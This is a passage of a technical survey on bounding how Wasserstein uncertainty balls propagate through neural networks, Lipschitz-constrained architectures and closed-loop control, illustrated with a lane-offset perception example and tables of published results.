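where d is the dimension and the side length is that of a cube containing nearly all the mass. With p = 2, L = 1, a side length of 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 15 points in one dimension and about 3 × 10^16 in ten. For images of 4,096 pixels with L = 0.2 m and ε = 0.1 m, it is more than 10^9,000.

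Optimised placement usually needs far fewer points, especially if the distribution varies in only a few directions. The paper's ten-dimensional test is an easy case of this kind. Its single neural-network layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and each of the others by at most 0.03, so nearly all of the steepness is in one direction, and the input's standard deviation in that direction is only 0.01. The test therefore provides little evidence about layers that mix many coordinates, and none about images.

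Centring the ambiguity set on the test set avoids the grid, but we still have to allow for sampling error and prove slope bounds that hold for moves in thousands of directions.

### Propagating through one layer at a time

We could propagate the ball through the network one layer at a time. If we use only a global Lipschitz constant for each layer, this just gives the norm-product bound.

Layer-by-layer propagation can improve on the norm product if we recompute the centre after each layer and use slopes that apply around it. For example, suppose the first layer applies a sigmoid, and the second multiplies its input by 10 and applies another sigmoid. The centre is a point mass at 5, which the first layer maps to 0.993. The table shows how the propagation factor falls as we use more information.

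| Information used | First layer | Second layer | Combined factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global constants | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Anchored slopes at the recomputed centre | 0.13 | 0.744 | 0.097 |
| The same, with second-layer inputs between 0 and 1 | 0.13 | 0.504 | 0.066 |
| Anchored slope of both layers together | – | – | 0.051 |

The second layer is steepest at 0, far from the recomputed centre, so its anchored slope is less than a third of its global constant. The third row also uses the fact that the first layer's outputs lie between 0 and 1.

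With several centre points, a ball loses information between layers because it does not show which points moved. Suppose the slopes in the first and second layers are 2 and 0.5 for one image, and 0.5 and 2 for another. Multiplying the slopes for each image separately gives a factor of 1. Propagating a ball uses the larger slope at each layer, which gives 2 × 2 = 4. Applying the theorem once is therefore better than applying it at every layer, if we can compute slopes for the whole network. The paper lists a similar idea, using the combined properties of several steps, as future work for dynamical systems.

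### Gaussian mixtures and random weights

In *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2026) also propagate distributions layer by layer, but through networks with random weights, such as Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about the weights as a probability distribution. The input is fixed, and the output is random because the weights are. They approximate the output distribution by a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of bell curves, and prove a bound on the W_2 error.

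A fixed input multiplied by Gaussian weights gives a Gaussian distribution after the first layer's multiplication. The method then repeats four steps.

1. Compress the current mixture by merging components with similar means.
2. Replace each remaining component with weighted points on a grid aligned with the directions in which it varies.
3. Apply the activation function to each point, which is exact.
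4. Multiply each point by the next layer's random weights, which turns it into a Gaussian. The result is a new mixture with one component per point.

The first two steps introduce errors that the method can compute or bound. At each layer, the method adds these new errors to the error from the previous layers and multiplies the sum by a Lipschitz constant. An error in an early layer is therefore multiplied by the constants of all later layers. For random weights, the constant is computed using the root-mean-square Lipschitz constant of the multiplication, as for the random amplifier in an earlier section.

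In one example, the two remaining layers have constants of 0.5 and 0.41, and the target for the final error is 0.2. Giving half of that target to each layer allows an error of 0.1/(0.5 × 0.41) = 0.49 at the first and 0.1/0.41 = 0.24 at the second. Five points are enough for the first layer. If the constants were above 1, the early layers would need the smaller errors and therefore more points.

*Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (2025) uses much the same cycle for dynamical systems. It replaces the centre with points, pushes them through the system, optionally merges some of them, and adds the noise to make the distribution continuous again. It then computes a new radius from the slopes and constants described above.

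### Proven and measured errors

Adams and colleagues compared their proven bounds with errors measured from 1,000 samples of each distribution. The table gives averages over 100 test inputs, with ten points per mixture component and at most five components after compression in the networks without dropout. Each error is relative to the root-mean-square size of the output. On this scale, a network that always outputs zero is at distance 1 from the approximate output distribution, so a bound above 1 does not rule out such a network.

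| Network | Measured error | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one random hidden layer | 0.0006 | 0.053 |
| MNIST, two random hidden layers | 0.0013 | 0.449 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), one random hidden layer | 0.0002 | 0.070 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two random hidden layers | 0.028 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, fixed convolutional layers and one random hidden layer | 0.006 | 0.577 |
| CIFAR-10, fixed convolutional layers and two random hidden layers | 0.049 | 2.36 |
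| CIFAR-10, dropout in the convolutional layers | 0.275 | 180 |

The approximations are much more accurate than the bounds guarantee. On MNIST, the second hidden layer roughly doubles the measured error but multiplies the bound by more than eight. Adams and colleagues attribute the growing looseness to the matrix norms they use for the fully connected layers.

In the first two CIFAR-10 rows, the convolutional layers and the image are fixed, so the layers output a single known vector and the approximation begins only after them. These rows therefore do not test propagation through convolutional layers. In the last row, dropout randomly switches off units in those layers, so the uncertainty does pass through them. The bound is then useless, since increasing the number of mixture components from 10 to 10,000 lowers it only to 145.

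The number of points can again grow exponentially, this time with the width of a layer. In practice, most of the variance in the Bayesian networks is in a few units, and the others need only one point each, so the method typically takes tenths of a second per input on a laptop. Dropout networks are harder because their output distributions have many separate peaks. For a small dropout network on MNIST, increasing the number of components from 10 to 10,000 reduces the bound from 0.94 to 0.36.

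*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) starts from random inputs instead, which is closer to the perception problem. It approximates the distribution after each layer by a single Gaussian with matching mean and covariance. Its experiments measure the Wasserstein distance between the approximate and true output distributions for 36 kinds of random network, with three input distributions each. In many cases, a simpler "mean-field" approximation gave an output distribution that was too narrow. The measured distances are for known input distributions, so they do not bound the error for other distributions in a Wasserstein ball.

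We could add an input ball to the method of Adams and colleagues by starting their error recursion with the effect of the input radius instead of zero. Using more points and components would still reduce the approximation errors, but each layer would multiply the inherited radius by its global constant. For a network with fixed weights, the final bound would include r times the norm product, however many points the method uses.

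## Networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant

The methods so far find a good Lipschitz bound for a finished network. An engineer who can still train the network can instead build it from layers that never increase distances, meaning that each has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, however deep it is. Multiplying its output by 0.2 m gives a lane-offset network with the bound of 0.2 m per unit assumed in earlier sections.

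### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm, so that the largest singular value is 1. It adds little to the training time, because the estimate needs only a few rounds of power iteration per step.

The method leaves the smaller singular values free, and Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) note in *LipSSD* that these values weaken the gradients. Suppose the direction that carries the lateral offset has a singular value of 0.8 in each of ten layers. The signal then shrinks to 0.8¹⁰, or about a tenth, of its original size, while the proven bound stays at 1, so the bound is about ten times too large.

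As with any norm product, the bound can be invalid if power iteration is stopped early or the certifying program has errors. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal check of one such program. The program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images against any change of size up to 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded.

### Orthogonal layers

An orthogonal layer has a weight matrix W whose singular values all equal 1. Since WᵀW = I, we have ‖W(x − y)‖² = (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y) = ‖x − y‖², so the layer preserves the distance between any two inputs x and y.

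Training steps break this property, and several methods restore it. Björck iteration replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Over four rounds, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. For s between 0 and 2, the new value lies between −1 and 1, so a single round also corrects a matrix that power iteration has left slightly too large.

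The activation function has to preserve distances too. ReLU does not, because it discards negative values. GroupSort sorts the entries of a layer within small groups, which only changes their order. It can represent |x| with a norm product equal to the function's Lipschitz constant, which is 1. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2. Both matrices have norm 1, so their norm product is 1, whereas the ReLU version had a norm product of 2.

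If no layer is wider than the one before it, a single-output network of this kind has a gradient of length exactly 1 at almost every input, so the norm product equals the Lipschitz constant. But the network is as steep near ordinary road images as it is elsewhere, so the local bounds from the earlier section cannot improve on the global one.

Convolutional layers require the most computation because their matrices are too large to orthogonalise directly. Some designs work in the frequency domain, which requires slower complex arithmetic. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids convolutions by shifting parts of the image sideways between orthogonal layers. Its optimiser moves each matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices, which adds at most five matrix multiplications per update, and a singular value decomposition removes the accumulated error once per epoch. On eight H100 processors,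 a billion-parameter LipNeXt model took 8.9 minutes per epoch on ImageNet, while BRONet, a frequency-domain design with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes.

### Layers that satisfy LipSDP by construction

LipSDP's inequality is harder to use in training than in checking a finished network, because it contains products of weights and multipliers and is not convex when both vary. A change of variables by ul Abdeen and colleagues makes it convex, but training still requires solving a large semidefinite program repeatedly. For larger networks, they split the inequality into separate conditions for each layer. They show that the best value for each layer is then its squared spectral norm, so the bound is again the product of the layers' spectral norms.

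Other designs use formulas whose weights satisfy the inequality automatically. A Sandwich layer, for example, computes

√2 AᵀΨ ReLU(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive scales. Training adjusts free parameters, and a formula that includes a matrix inverse turns them into A and B at every step. After training, the engineer can compute the weights once and store them.

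Convex potential layers have the form x − (2/‖W‖²) × W ReLU(Wᵀx + b). With one unit, W = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1. The usual rule for residual blocks would give a bound of 1 + 2 = 3. The actual constant is smaller because ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, so the layer's slope lies between −1 and 1.

Kuang and colleagues argue that the plain norm product can compete with these designs if training penalises it. In a chain of square matrices whose product is the identity, the norm product is smallest when the singular values of each matrix are all equal, and it then equals the true Lipschitz constant. They combined the penalty with an activation that outputs both the cosine and the sine of each entry. On MNIST, this combination had the lowest training loss at seven of ten Lipschitz limits between 10 and 100, although test accuracy was between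 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit.

### Accuracy on images

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and would provably still classify correctly after any change up to a stated Euclidean distance. The table gives Hu and colleagues' best results at two distances. Their CIFAR models were also trained on synthetic images.

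| Dataset | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported |

These distances are small. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 36/255 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by 0.65 grey levels, and 108/255 to changing it by 2. For ImageNet, a separate model trained for a distance of 1 had 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers exceed 85% accuracy, so the constraint still greatly reduces accuracy on varied images.

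There is less evidence on regression, and it is less encouraging. Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it, with a Lipschitz limit of 1 in a learned norm. When images were compressed to 32 numbers, the mean squared training error per pixel was 0.0191 for the network with sandwich layers and 0.0173 for the one with convex potential layers, compared with 0.0172 for principal component analysis, a linear method. Only the cosine–sine network did clearly better than principal component analysis, with an error of 0.0133.

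Lébé and colleagues built an object detector with Lipschitz-constrained layers but left the part that predicts box positions unconstrained, because they consider it an open question how expressive Lipschitz networks are for regression. The detector therefore has no Lipschitz bound for the box positions, which are its output most like a lane offset.

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) certifies a regression task, estimating pose from runway markings or a slow-vehicle sign. All the sampled errors were within the certified bounds. The error bound requires a fixed Lipschitz bound for the encoder, so the design omits batch normalisation, whose scaling depends on statistics gathered during training. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) avoids the same problem by using layers that subtract the mean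 but do not rescale.

### Why a small constant is not a gain in itself

Dividing all of a classifier's scores by ten divides its Lipschitz constant by ten without changing any decision. It also divides the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next, by ten. The distance within which the decision provably cannot change is

margin / (√2 × L),

so it stays the same. With a margin of 3 and L = 10 it is 0.21, and with a margin of 0.3 and L = 1 it is 0.21 again.

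In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) conclude that a limit of L = 1 does not restrict which decisions a classifier can make. They trained such a network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. In practice the limit matters because the usual training loss depends on the size of the scores. Engineers compensate with a temperature, which rescales the scores inside the loss and has the same effect on the loss as changing L. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers with different limits and found that confidence matched accuracy best at L of about 32. That network was also much more accurate than the one with L = 1.

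A lane-offset network does not have this freedom, because its output is in metres. Dividing the output by ten lowers L from 2 to 0.2 but reports an offset of 1 m as 0.1 m. The controller must then multiply by ten, which restores L to 2. The useful quantity is the error tolerance divided by L, the distance an image must move before the estimate can change by the whole tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.7 m and L = 0.2, this distance is 3.5.

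### The slope that an accurate network needs

Suppose two images are a distance a apart and their true offsets differ by b. A network that estimates both offsets exactly changes its output by b over a distance a, so L is at least b/a. If each estimate may be wrong by up to e, the two estimates still differ by at least b − 2e, and therefore

L ≥ (b − 2e)/a.

The autoencoders above are a special case because they can only reconstruct images exactly if L is at least 1, since the output must change by as much as the input.

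An engineer can calculate this floor before training anything, by taking the largest value of (b − 2e)/a over all pairs of labelled images. For a finite set of different images, no higher floor exists if the largest value is positive. The function

f(x) = the smallest value of yᵢ + e + L‖x − xᵢ‖ over the labelled images xᵢ with offsets yᵢ

has Lipschitz constant at most L and errors of at most e on the set when L equals the floor. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with constant 1 can approximate any single-output function with constant 1 on a bounded set. The architecture is therefore not the obstacle in principle, although a good fit to labelled images does not guarantee accuracy on new ones.

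For the running example, suppose the road is uniform except for a vertical lane marking three pixels wide, which is near the left edge of the image when the car is at one end of its 3.5 m range and near the right edge when it is at the other. The two images differ in six columns of 64 pixels each, so their distance is √384 ≈ 19.6 times the marking's contrast with the road. The table gives the resulting floors and the output radius for an input radius of 0.5.

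| Contrast of the marking | Distance between the images | Smallest L, exact estimates | Smallest L, errors up to 0.3 m | Output radius, errors up to 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.6 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.07 m |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.15 m |
| 0.1 | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.48 | 0.74 m |
| 0.02 | 0.39 | 8.93 | 7.40 | 3.7 m (vacuous) |

A network can't be both accurate enough and have a small enough output radius when the floor on L exceeds the desired output radius divided by the input radius. An output radius of 0.1 m requires L ≤ 0.2, and such a network can keep its errors within 0.3 m only if the contrast is at least 0.74. At a contrast of 0.1, a network with L = 0.2 must have an error of at least (3.5 − 0.2 × 1.96)/2 = 1.55 m on one of the two images, compared with 1.75 m for a network that always outputs 0 m.

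Neither better training nor a tighter bound can remove this conflict. The anchored slope has the same floor, because both images can occur in the test set. A shift of 0.5 is large compared with the information in a faint marking. At a contrast of 0.1, erasing the marking moves an image by only 1.39, so a W_1 ball of radius 0.5 allows the marking to vanish from 36% of the images. If faint markings are rare, the engineer can treat those images as escaped mass, as in the previous section. Otherwise, the engineer needs a smaller input radius or a distance between images that gives more weight to the marking.

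### Distributional guarantees

Cranko and colleagues used the propagation inequality in 2018 to justify Lipschitz constraints as protection against distribution shift. They push a W_1 ball of labelled inputs through the hidden layers and bound the mean loss of the last layer over the resulting ball. The worst mean loss exceeds the mean training loss by at most

r × (Lipschitz constant of the last layer's loss) × (Lipschitz constant of the hidden layers).

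Their derivation assumes that the last layer's loss is convex and Lipschitz in the features for each label. The transport cost must be a plain distance, with enough weight on labels that changing them never raises the worst case. Absolute error meets the conditions on the loss, as does cross-entropy after a linear last layer. Squared error does not unless the outputs are bounded. The upper bound itself does not require convexity, since the earlier proof of the mean-loss bound did not use it.

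The guarantee does not depend on how the network was trained. A conventional network with a Lipschitz bound of 20 has the same kind of guarantee as a constrained one with a bound of 0.2, but its added term is a hundred times larger.

For W_2 balls, a small global constant may not be necessary. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* shows that, for small r, the worst-case mean loss rises by about r times the root-mean-square size of the loss gradient over the test distribution, with a remainder proportional to r². The average size of the gradient therefore matters more than its maximum. However, the proof requires the gradient to change gradually, which fails for ReLU networks because their gradients jump.

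The same paper bounds how quickly Lipschitz-constrained networks trained on the worst-case loss approach the lowest achievable value of that loss. Up to a logarithmic factor, the bound shrinks as n^(−α/(2d+3α)) for n samples, d inputs and a target function of smoothness α. With 4,096 pixels as inputs and α = 1, the exponent is −1/8195, so the bound gives no practical assurance for images.

Certified accuracy is a distributional guarantee over a W_∞ ball. The W_1 ball of the same radius contains this ball, so its worst-case loss is at least as high, as Cranko and colleagues prove. A certified accuracy therefore does not necessarily hold over the W_1 ball.

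The failure bound from the earlier section can convert certified accuracy into a guarantee over a Wasserstein ball. For any distance u, the error rate over a W_p ball of radius r is at most the share of test images not certified at u, plus (r/u)^p. For the CIFAR-10 model in the table, consider balls of radius 0.05 around the test images, with the labels fixed. This radius is equivalent to changing every pixel value by 0.23 grey levels. The model's accuracy is at least 81.7% over the W_∞ ball. With the best u from the reported distances, the bound guarantees 69% accuracy over the W_2 ball and 51% over the W_1 ball.

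## What happens to the radius in a chain or a control loop

The output ball of a perception network is the input ball of the next module. Suppose a network that estimates lane offset has a Lipschitz bound of 20 m per unit of image distance. The planner shifts its target path by at most 2 m for each metre of change in the estimated offset, and the controller turns the wheels by at most 1.5 degrees for each metre of change in the path. Applying the propagation inequality three times gives a combined factor of 20 × 2 × 1.5 = 60 degrees per unit, so an input radius of 0.5 becomes a steering radius of 30 degrees.

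The limited range of the offsets lowers this figure. No two distributions of estimates are more than 3.5 m apart, so the steering radius is at most 3.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 10.5 degrees. With a network bound of 0.2 m per unit, the steering radius would be 0.3 degrees. Errors that arise later in the chain pass through fewer modules. An error of 0.05 m between the network and the planner adds only 0.05 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.15 degrees.

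### Bounding several modules together

Multiplying the modules' Lipschitz constants can greatly overstate their combined effect, as it can with the layers of a network. If one module multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, the product of their constants is 100. But the two modules together return the original inputs, so the true constant is 1.

Finding the joint constant directly requires access to both modules, which may come from different suppliers. A well-chosen distance at the interface gives the same result without that access, and the suppliers only have to agree on its weights. If we divide changes in the first intermediate signal by 10 and multiply changes in the second by 10, each module has a constant of 1, so the product of the constants is also 1. Rescaling the units of a ReLU network works the same way.

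If the planner and controller are also ReLU networks, LipSDP and its faster versions can treat all three modules as one deep network. This does not work directly for a hand-written planner that searches over possible paths.

Chaining also requires the output radius to have the same order as the input radius. The theorem of Ernst and colleagues turns a W_2p radius into a W_p radius, so each use halves the order. A W_8 radius becomes a W_1 radius after three modules, and the theorem cannot bound the output of a fourth. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* gives this as a reason not to use such bounds for repeated propagation.

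### Planners that switch

A planner that passes a stopped van on either the left or the right has no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose it sets a target path 1.5 m to the left if the estimated offset is left of a switching point, and 1.5 m to the right otherwise. Two estimates a millimetre apart can then lead to targets 3 m apart.

We can still bound the radius by treating each crossing of the switch like a failure. Let J be the size of the jump, here 3 m, let ρ be the W_p radius of the estimates, and let m(u) be the share of tested estimates within a distance u of the switch. The earlier argument about near misses then gives, for any u,

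W_1 radius of the targets ≤ J × (m(u) + (ρ/u)^p).

If the target also varies on each side of the switch with Lipschitz constant L, we add L × ρ.

Suppose 1% of the tested estimates lie within 0.5 m of the switch and ρ is 0.1 m. With u = 0.5 m, the bound is 3 × (0.01 + 0.2) = 0.63 m for a W_1 ball and 3 × (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.15 m for a W_2 ball. If 20% of the estimates lie that close, the bounds rise to 1.2 m and 0.72 m. The region-by-region theorem gives the same W_1 bound because it allows functions with jumps. It assigns the constant J to estimates near the switch, weighted by their share of the mass, and the slope J/u to the others.

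An engineer can estimate m(u) from the test set, but summarising the result by its mean would be a mistake because the targets now form two groups and their mean may lie inside the van.

### The recursion for a control loop

In a control loop, each estimate affects where the vehicle goes and therefore what the camera sees next. Consider a controller that removes a tenth of the estimated offset in each frame, so that

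next offset = offset − 0.1 × estimate.

Let r_k be the W_p distance, after k frames, between the distribution of offsets in deployment and the distribution under test conditions. One more frame changes this distance in two ways. First, the existing difference passes through the loop. If two cars under test conditions start a distance d apart, they are at most Γ × d apart one frame later, where Γ is the loop gain. Second, the new conditions alter the images. If they move the images by s, in the same p-th-power average, they change the estimates by at most L × s and the offsets by at most w = 0.1 × L × s. By the triangle inequality,

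r_(k+1) ≤ Γ × r_k + w.

Repeating this k times gives

r_k ≤ Γ^k × r_0 + w × (1 + Γ + … + Γ^(k−1)).

If Γ is below 1, the effect of the starting radius shrinks to zero and the bound approaches w/(1 − Γ). If Γ is 1, the bound grows by w in every frame. If Γ is above 1, the bound grows exponentially.

With L = 0.2 m per unit and s = 0.5, w is 0.01 m. The table shows the bound at 30 frames a second when r_0 is zero.

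| Loop gain Γ | After 1 second | After 10 seconds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.096 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| 0.99 | 0.26 m | 0.95 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0.3 m | 3 m | none |
| 1.05 | 0.66 m | about 450 km | none |

The image shift s has to cover the images the car encounters in deployment, including those that arise because it has drifted. A test set from well-centred driving contains few images from a drifted car, so it provides little evidence of how dusk or rain changes them.

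### Why a Lipschitz bound cannot show that feedback works

Suppose the estimate changes by h metres for each metre of change in the true offset. The next offset then changes by 1 − 0.1h metres. An accurate network has h = 1, which gives a loop gain of 0.9.

A Lipschitz bound of 1 on this response limits only the size of h, so it also allows h = −1. In that case the controller steers the wrong way and the gain is 1.1. Therefore, if the car would not return to the centre by itself, combining the modules' constants cannot give a gain below 1. For that, we also need a lower limit on h. If h lies between 0.5 and 1.5 everywhere, the gain is at most 0.95, and the radius in the example settles at no more than 0.2 m.

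A bound on the error can replace the lower limit on h. If the estimates under test conditions are wrong by at most 0.3 m at every offset, the errors at any two offsets differ by at most 0.6 m. The recursion becomes r_(k+1) ≤ 0.9 × r_k + 0.06 + w, whose limit is 0.7 m for w = 0.01 m.

The radius bound also depends on the choice of distance. Take a stable system with two variables, in which the first becomes 0.9 times itself plus the second, and the second becomes 0.9 times itself. In the Euclidean norm, one step can stretch distances by a factor of 1.53. Multiplying the constants of 50 steps therefore gives 1.7 billion, although the 50 steps together have a Lipschitz constant of 0.29. If we count changes in the second variable 20 times as heavily, the one-step Lipschitz constant is 0.93. Converting the final radius back to the Euclidean norm multiplies it by at most 20, and we do this only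 once.

A switching planner can push the gain above 1 even when the rest of the loop is stable. Suppose the car moves a tenth of the way to its target each frame, and the target jumps by 3 m at the switch. For a W_1 ball, each frame then adds up to 0.1 × 3 × (m(u) + r_k/u) to the radius. With u = 0.5 m, the term in r_k raises the gain from 0.9 to 1.5. The crossing share cannot exceed 1, so the radius stops growing at about 3 m, the distance between the two paths. By then the bound is too loose to show on which side the car will pass. A planner that chooses a side once and keeps to it adds the crossing term once instead of every frame.

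### From the vehicle's state to the image

Multiplying the camera's constant by the network's gives an especially loose bound. In the earlier example of a lane marking on a uniform road, the marking moves across 61 pixels as the car crosses its 3.5 m range, so one pixel corresponds to about 0.057 m. At full contrast, a one-pixel shift changes the image by 11.3, or about 197 units per metre of offset.

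To give exact estimates in that example, the network needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.18 m per unit. The product of the camera's and the network's constants is then at least 35 metres of estimate per metre of offset, although the camera and an exact network together have a constant of 1. The bound on the loop gain of the controller above would be 4.5 instead of 0.9. Bounding the camera and the network as a single function of the vehicle's state solves this problem, but it requires a model of the camera and the scene.

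Such a function can still be very steep or jump. If a camera model samples the brightness at one point per pixel, the image jumps whenever an edge crosses a sampling point. Real pixels average the light over a small area, which turns the jump into a steep slope. Nearby objects make the slope steeper because they move across the image faster. When the car moves sideways, the outline of a van 1 m away shifts 20 times as far in the image as a marking 20 m away, and the van quickly uncovers or hides what is behind it. If the network's estimate changes abruptly at such a point, we can treat that point like a planner's switch and count the share of states near it.

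### Tracking the state and the estimate together

Separate balls for the state and the estimate do not determine the distribution of the next state, because they do not specify which estimate belongs to which car. With the mirrored camera from the earlier example, a controller that subtracts the full estimate would move every car from 0.8 m off centre to 1.6 m off centre, instead of back to the centre.

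The recursion above avoids this problem because it compares pairs of cars and follows each car's own estimate through the controller. If the controller uses earlier estimates, as a filter does, we have to include its memory in the state.

The rule from Aolaritei and colleagues for adding the radii of a signal and its noise assumes that the two are independent. A raindrop on the lens can violate this assumption by biasing the estimates for many frames, so that the car's position comes to depend on the drop. We can then either make the drop part of the state or include its worst average effect in w.

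### Region-by-region bounds over fifty steps

*Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* applies its region-by-region bound repeatedly to dynamical systems. In Theorem 7.1, the bound from each step becomes the input radius for the next, and the method recomputes the points, slopes and constants each time. If the discretisation error is at most ε at every step and the system has a Lipschitz constant L below 1 in the state and noise together, the bound's limit is at most L × ε/(1 − L). With L = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, the limit is at most 0.04.

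The paper tests the theorem on three noisy systems: a neural-network layer with three state variables, Mountain Car (a standard model of a car whose engine is too weak to drive straight up a hill), and the linear model of four connected water tanks. The table compares the W_2 bounds with distances estimated from 500,000 samples.

| System | Step | Global Lipschitz bound | Region-wise bound | Sampled distance |
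|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural layer | 1 | 0.202 | 0.121 | 0.012 |
| Neural layer | 10 | 0.345 | 0.160 | 0.010 |
| Neural layer | 50 | 0.356 | 0.160 | 0.010 |
| Mountain Car | 1 | 0.063 | 0.055 | 0.026 |
| Mountain Car | 10 | 99.0 | 3.00 | 0.076 |
| Mountain Car | 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.18 | 0.068 |
| Water tanks | 1 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.082 |
| Water tanks | 10 | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.077 |
| Water tanks | 50 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.077 |

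For Mountain Car, the global bound roughly doubles at every step, while the region-wise bound levels off because the system's outputs have a limited range. Once it levels off, the region-wise ball may include every distribution the system can produce, even though its radius is far smaller than the global one.

The neural layer is a more convincing case. It contracts, so both bounds converge, and the region-wise bound is less than half the global one, though still 16 times the sampled distance. For the water tanks, which are linear, the two bounds coincide. The bound reaches 0.526 at step 8 and then falls, which is possible because the discretisation error changes from step to step.

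These systems have at most four state variables and no camera. The experiment also starts from a known distribution with known noise, so the table measures only the error from replacing distributions with points. A distribution shift in deployment would add to the radius.

### Uncertain starting points and noise

*Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* allows both the starting distribution and the noise to be uncertain. It adds the noise radius θ_ω to the recursion at every step. For a system with L below 1, the limit is at most

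θ_ω/(1 − L) + L × ε/(1 − L).

Using more points reduces the second term. The first remains because uncertain noise enters at every step.

The table gives the W_2 radius after 20 steps for a starting radius of 0.01. The pendulum is a neural network with two hidden layers that imitates a real pendulum's motion. The Double Spiral rotates the state by 22.5 degrees, in a direction that depends on the sign of its first coordinate, and scales it by 0.8.

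| System | Noise radius 0.001 | Noise radius 0.01 | Noise radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | 0.358 | 0.393 | 0.748 |
| Double Spiral | 0.054 | 0.099 | 0.544 |
| Pendulum network | 0.433 | 0.620 | 2.497 |

Raising the noise radius by 0.09 raises the final radius by 3.9 times as much for the tanks and 21 times as much for the pendulum. From these multiples over 20 steps, we estimate loop gains of about 0.75 for the tanks and 1.004 for the pendulum, so the pendulum's noise radii add up almost in full. The paper attributes the pendulum's growing radius to loose slope bounds for the network.

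The paper treats the Double Spiral system as contracting, but the system's update rule jumps where the first coordinate changes sign. The states (0, −0.5) and (0.001, −0.5) are 0.001 apart, and one step later they are 0.31 apart. The system therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the theorem about limits does not apply. The published radii rise with the noise radius exactly as they would for a slope of 0.8 everywhere, so they appear to leave out the jump. A valid bound would need a term for the probability mass near the boundary, as for the switching planner.

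The paper's experiments mainly use the radius to locate means. The mean of the true distribution must lie within the ball's radius of the centre's mean. For a switched system that steers around obstacles, the paper concludes that the mean state never enters an obstacle before reaching the target. This is a weak form of safety, because the mean can stay clear of an obstacle while many trajectories hit it. The failure-probability bounds from the earlier section would give a more useful guarantee.

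### Exact tubes for linear systems

For linear systems with known matrices, we can propagate many steps at once. Aolaritei, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein Tube MPC with Exact Uncertainty Propagation*, use this in model predictive control, which plans a short sequence of actions and replans at every step. They split the state into a nominal trajectory, which the controller chooses, and an error that the noise causes. If A_K is the matrix of the system with feedback, the error follows

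e_(t+1) = A_K × e_t + noise.

After t steps, the error equals a single matrix D = [I, A_K, A_K², …] times the whole noise sequence. Aolaritei and colleagues put one W_1 ball around the distribution of that sequence and push it through D. The result is exactly a ball of the same radius, with distance along each singular direction of D divided by the corresponding singular value. The balls for all time steps form a Wasserstein tube. It shows which directions the noise affects most and avoids multiplying the norms of successive steps.

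The propagation is exact, but the ball around the noise sequence can still be too large. If each step's noise has a W_2 radius of 0.01, the rule from Aolaritei and colleagues' companion paper gives a sequence of t steps a radius of 0.01 × √t. Suppose the error is a single number that shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step. After 100 steps, pushing the joint ball through D gives a radius of 0.23, while the simple recursion gives 0.1. The joint ball gives a larger radius because it allows the noise's entire deviation to fall in the last few steps. Gracia and colleagues make the related point that such bounds grow without limit over time.

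Planned actions move only the centre of each ball in the tube, while the ball's size and shape depend on the feedback gain. So choosing another path can take the car further from an obstacle but cannot reduce the uncertainty.

The controller requires the average constraint value over the worst fraction γ of outcomes to be safe for every distribution in the ball. If the true noise distribution is in the ball, this guarantees a violation probability of at most γ at each predicted time step. The method also assumes bounded, independent noise and exact state measurements. Perception errors depend on the state, so they do not fit this noise model.

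### Motion planners with Wasserstein guarantees

Gracia and colleagues learn the balls from recorded trajectories instead of propagating one from the start. Their system is linear, or becomes linear with suitable feedback, so the distribution of its tracking error converges. A ball learned at a late enough step can therefore cover the error distributions at all later steps with only a slightly larger radius.

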